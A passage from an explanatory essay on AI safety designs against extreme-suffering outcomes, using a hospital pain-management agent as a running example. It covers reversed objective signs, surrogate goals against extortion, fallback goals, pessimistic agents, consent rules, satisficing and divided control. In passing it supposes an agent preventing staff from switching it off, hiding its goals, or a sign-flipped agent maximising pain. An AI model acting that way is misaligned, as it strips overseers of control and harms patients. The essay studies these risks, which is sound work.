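|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the worst outcomes out of the objective | agent doesn't seek the worst pain, but may still hurt or kill | helps if the limits cover simulations | makes extreme threats less effective |
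| Surrogate goal | helps if the agent keeps the goal | no help | helps if the criminal switches target |
| Fallback goal | helps if a separate check notices | no help | no help |
| Pessimism, with a mentor | prevents only new kinds of harm | helps if such simulations are new | no help |
| Consent | prevents forced treatment, but not neglect | helps if simulated patients have rights | no help |
| Stopping at "good enough" | limits the harm if the score has a floor | fewer simulations | limits the threat if the score has a floor |
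| Divided control | limits the harm to one share | no help | no help |

### Leaving the worst outcomes out of the objective

Reversing one sign would turn an agent that maximises V, a complete account of human values, into one that maximises −V. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, therefore recommends keeping an agent's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. Designers would not give the agent a full account of human values, and would especially leave out the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. People who label examples for it would give death and everything worse the same label. The agent would also avoid side effects unless its operators had approved them. If the sign of its objective were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information needed to find something worse.

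In the hospital, the agent could use pain scores from 0 to 6 and treat anything worse, including death, as a single category that requires a doctor. If the sign of its objective were reversed, it would put patients into that category using as few resources as possible. It might kill them or cause severe pain, but it would have no reason to seek the greatest possible agony.

The drawback is that the agent can't tell a patient at 7 from one at 10, so the hospital still needs doctors for the patients who need help most. Arbital accepts that designers of early, more powerful systems should not try to teach them human values in general.

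One reader of the article objected that an agent forced to choose between extinction and something worse would not care which it got, and that it would not grant death to a severely ill person who begged for it. Another doubted that an agent could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid, because people value being free of pain only in comparison with being in pain. Coarse labels are a partial answer, but they suit a pain service badly because much of its work is distinguishing severe pain from mild pain.

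### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives rivals something harmless to threaten. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. People who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

The pain service could similarly adopt the goal of preventing people from burning money to put pressure on it. Suppose stopping the pumps would cost the criminal £1,000, and the service would give in to that threat 30% of the time. With the new goal, it also gives in 30% of the time when the criminal threatens to burn £1,000. If it refuses and the criminal burns the money, the criminal loses £1,000 and the patients keep their morphine.

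The hospital still pays as many ransoms as before. Baumann recommends this because rivals might punish an agent for adopting a goal that made threats less profitable, and they would aim the punishment at what the agent originally cared about.

Rivals also have to know about the surrogate goal and believe in it. Once the agent has adopted the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret, since revealing it invites threats. A criminal might threaten both the pumps and the money to make the threat bigger. Baumann adds, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that private information is a problem because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

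Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a method with three separate steps, in which the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn money, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

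The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the model should have acted as usual. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats.

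The experiment tested only the target of the threats, not whether a rival would switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a hospital could also have nurses give the morphine by hand. It is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

A surrogate goal might also protect against a reversed sign. If the agent's objective treats a piece of paper with a certain code on it as the worst possible thing, an agent with the sign reversed will make such pieces of paper instead of torturing people. Arbital objects that the agent would want to delete this goal from its successors, because the goal is the only reason anyone would make the paper. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals unchanged, though he admits that nobody knows how best to build this in.

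He also discusses an objective devised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that gives good results with either sign. In the hospital, the agent might score 1 if drugs relieve everyone's pain, −1 if nerve blocks do, and 0 otherwise. With the sign reversed, the agent would use nerve blocks instead of drugs. But the objective gives the agent no reason to relieve half the patients if it can't relieve them all, and it scores torture the same as ordinary pain.

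Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and can renegotiate if the default outcome is worse than necessary for both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni warns that agents may still fail to adopt such improvements, for instance because they have already made binding commitments that rule them out.

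### Fallback goals

Another approach is to give the agent a simpler goal to switch to if something goes wrong. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that it may be much easier to avoid very bad outcomes than to get everything right. The pain service might fall back on continuing each patient's last prescription from a doctor and calling the human pain team. The service would lose little except the agent's help while the fallback is in use.

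It is hard to decide when to switch to the fallback. Nurses who record patients' pain independently would soon notice a reversed sign, but they wouldn't notice the simulated patients. If the agent itself decides when to switch, a reversed sign may affect that decision too. The choice of fallback also matters. Sotala and Gloor warn that a fallback of reducing suffering would give rival superintelligences a reason to create suffering as a threat.

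*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests a narrower kind of fallback by training models to rank success above a fallback and a fallback above an error. Suppose success earns 1, the fallback 0.6 and an error 0. A model that maximises its expected reward should then attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 60%. Otherwise it should fall back by undoing its changes, telling the user it is stuck or passing the task to another model. In navigation, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, models learned to use the fallback selectively and still performed well. The method helps when a task is too hard, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal. If the sign of the reward were reversed, for example, errors would earn the most.

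Developers can also prepare for goals that turn out to be wrong. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) presents research on training models to do less harm if they turn out to be misaligned.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outcomes

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges each plan by the worst result it considers reasonably likely. The agent has many models of how the world might work. It selects them from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

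Suppose the pain service can use a standard drug, which always earns a reward of 0.7, or a new one whose reward is uncertain. The service assigns 60% probability to a model in which the new drug earns 0.9, 36% to one in which it earns 0.75, and 4% to one in which it is often fatal and earns 0.1. The new drug's expected reward is about 0.81, so an ordinary maximiser uses it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent also uses it, because the first two models cover 96% of its belief and the new drug earns at least 0.75 in both. With β at 0.97, the agent must also consider the third model, in which the new drug earns only 0.1, so it uses the standard drug.

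Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a doctor, choose for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never needs the mentor's help. They also prove that designers can choose β so that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event from a given class. This protects against disasters that the designers can't describe exactly, as long as the agent's set of models is suitable and includes the true one.

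In the hospital, this guarantee could prevent the agent from simulating conscious patients, if nobody has done that before. But many patients have already spent a night in agony without morphine, so the guarantee doesn't stop the agent from causing another such night. It also doesn't correct the reward, so if the sign is reversed, the agent learns to use familiar methods to cause at least as much pain as the doctor does.

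The ideal agent would need an impractical amount of computation, and Cohen and Hutter leave practical approximations to later work. Too much caution can also do harm. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which agents that always assumed the worst did badly.

### Consent

A hospital can forbid the agent to treat anyone without their consent, whatever the effect on its score. If the sign of its objective were reversed, the agent still couldn't inject patients with painful drugs against their will. It could leave them in pain, though, unless they also had a right to treatment. Simulated patients would be protected only if the rule covered them. Sotala and Gloor point out that extreme suffering can be objectionable under rights-based theories even without a specific right to avoid it, because a mind that can't escape its suffering has lost its autonomy.

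A consent rule makes it harder to help people who can't consent, such as an unconscious patient who needs an operation. It also doesn't settle conflicts between one patient's rights and another's, which Häyry's theory leaves open too. If the rule requires the agent to minimise rights violations by everyone, rivals can extort it by threatening to violate someone's rights, just as they could when it was minimising pain. A rule that only forbids the agent from violating rights itself gives it no reason to give in to such threats.

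### Stopping at "good enough"

The hospital could set the agent's score to stop improving once average pain falls below 2 out of 10. The agent would then have no reason to simulate thousands of patients to get from 2 to 1.9, but it would also have no reason to relieve the pain that remains.

A strict maximiser may still go to extremes to make sure it reaches the target. If it is 99% certain that pain will stay below 2, it can still gain by becoming 99.9% certain, perhaps by preventing staff from switching it off. The hospital could instead have it accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. But killing the patients would also keep pain below 2, so the criteria for an acceptable plan have to cover more than pain.

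Baumann mentions a different approach, Armstrong's proposal to make threats smaller by putting a floor on the utility function. If the pain service's score can't go below −100, threatening to cause 1,000 units of pain is no more effective than threatening to cause 100. An agent with a reversed sign would also gain nothing from causing more than 100. But once the patients' pain reached 100 units, a correctly working agent would have no reason to stop it from getting worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse found the same fault in any low limit on badness.

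### Dividing control

People who disagree about values can divide resources, as in Bostrom's proposal to keep the Milky Way for people and turn other galaxies into hedonium. In the hospital, one ward could use a program that minimises pain, and another a program that keeps patients as alert as possible. This is somewhat less efficient, because the wards can no longer move staff and drugs to wherever they would do the most good.

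Dividing control among programs also limits the damage from a single error. Suppose five independent programs each run 20 of the hospital's 100 beds, and each has a 1% chance of a reversed sign. On average, one patient is affected, the same as with a single program for all 100 beds. But the chance that every patient is affected falls from 1% to one in ten billion, while the chance that any patient is affected rises from 1% to about 5%. If the programs share code, one bug could reverse all of them, and most of this benefit disappears.

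More decision-makers can also mean more conflicts, and some of the decision-makers may be cruel. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence that gives every living person a planet or galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some people would use their territory to inflict suffering on a huge scale. The head of one ward might likewise believe that pain builds character, so the wards would need some shared rules, such as a right for every patient to leave.
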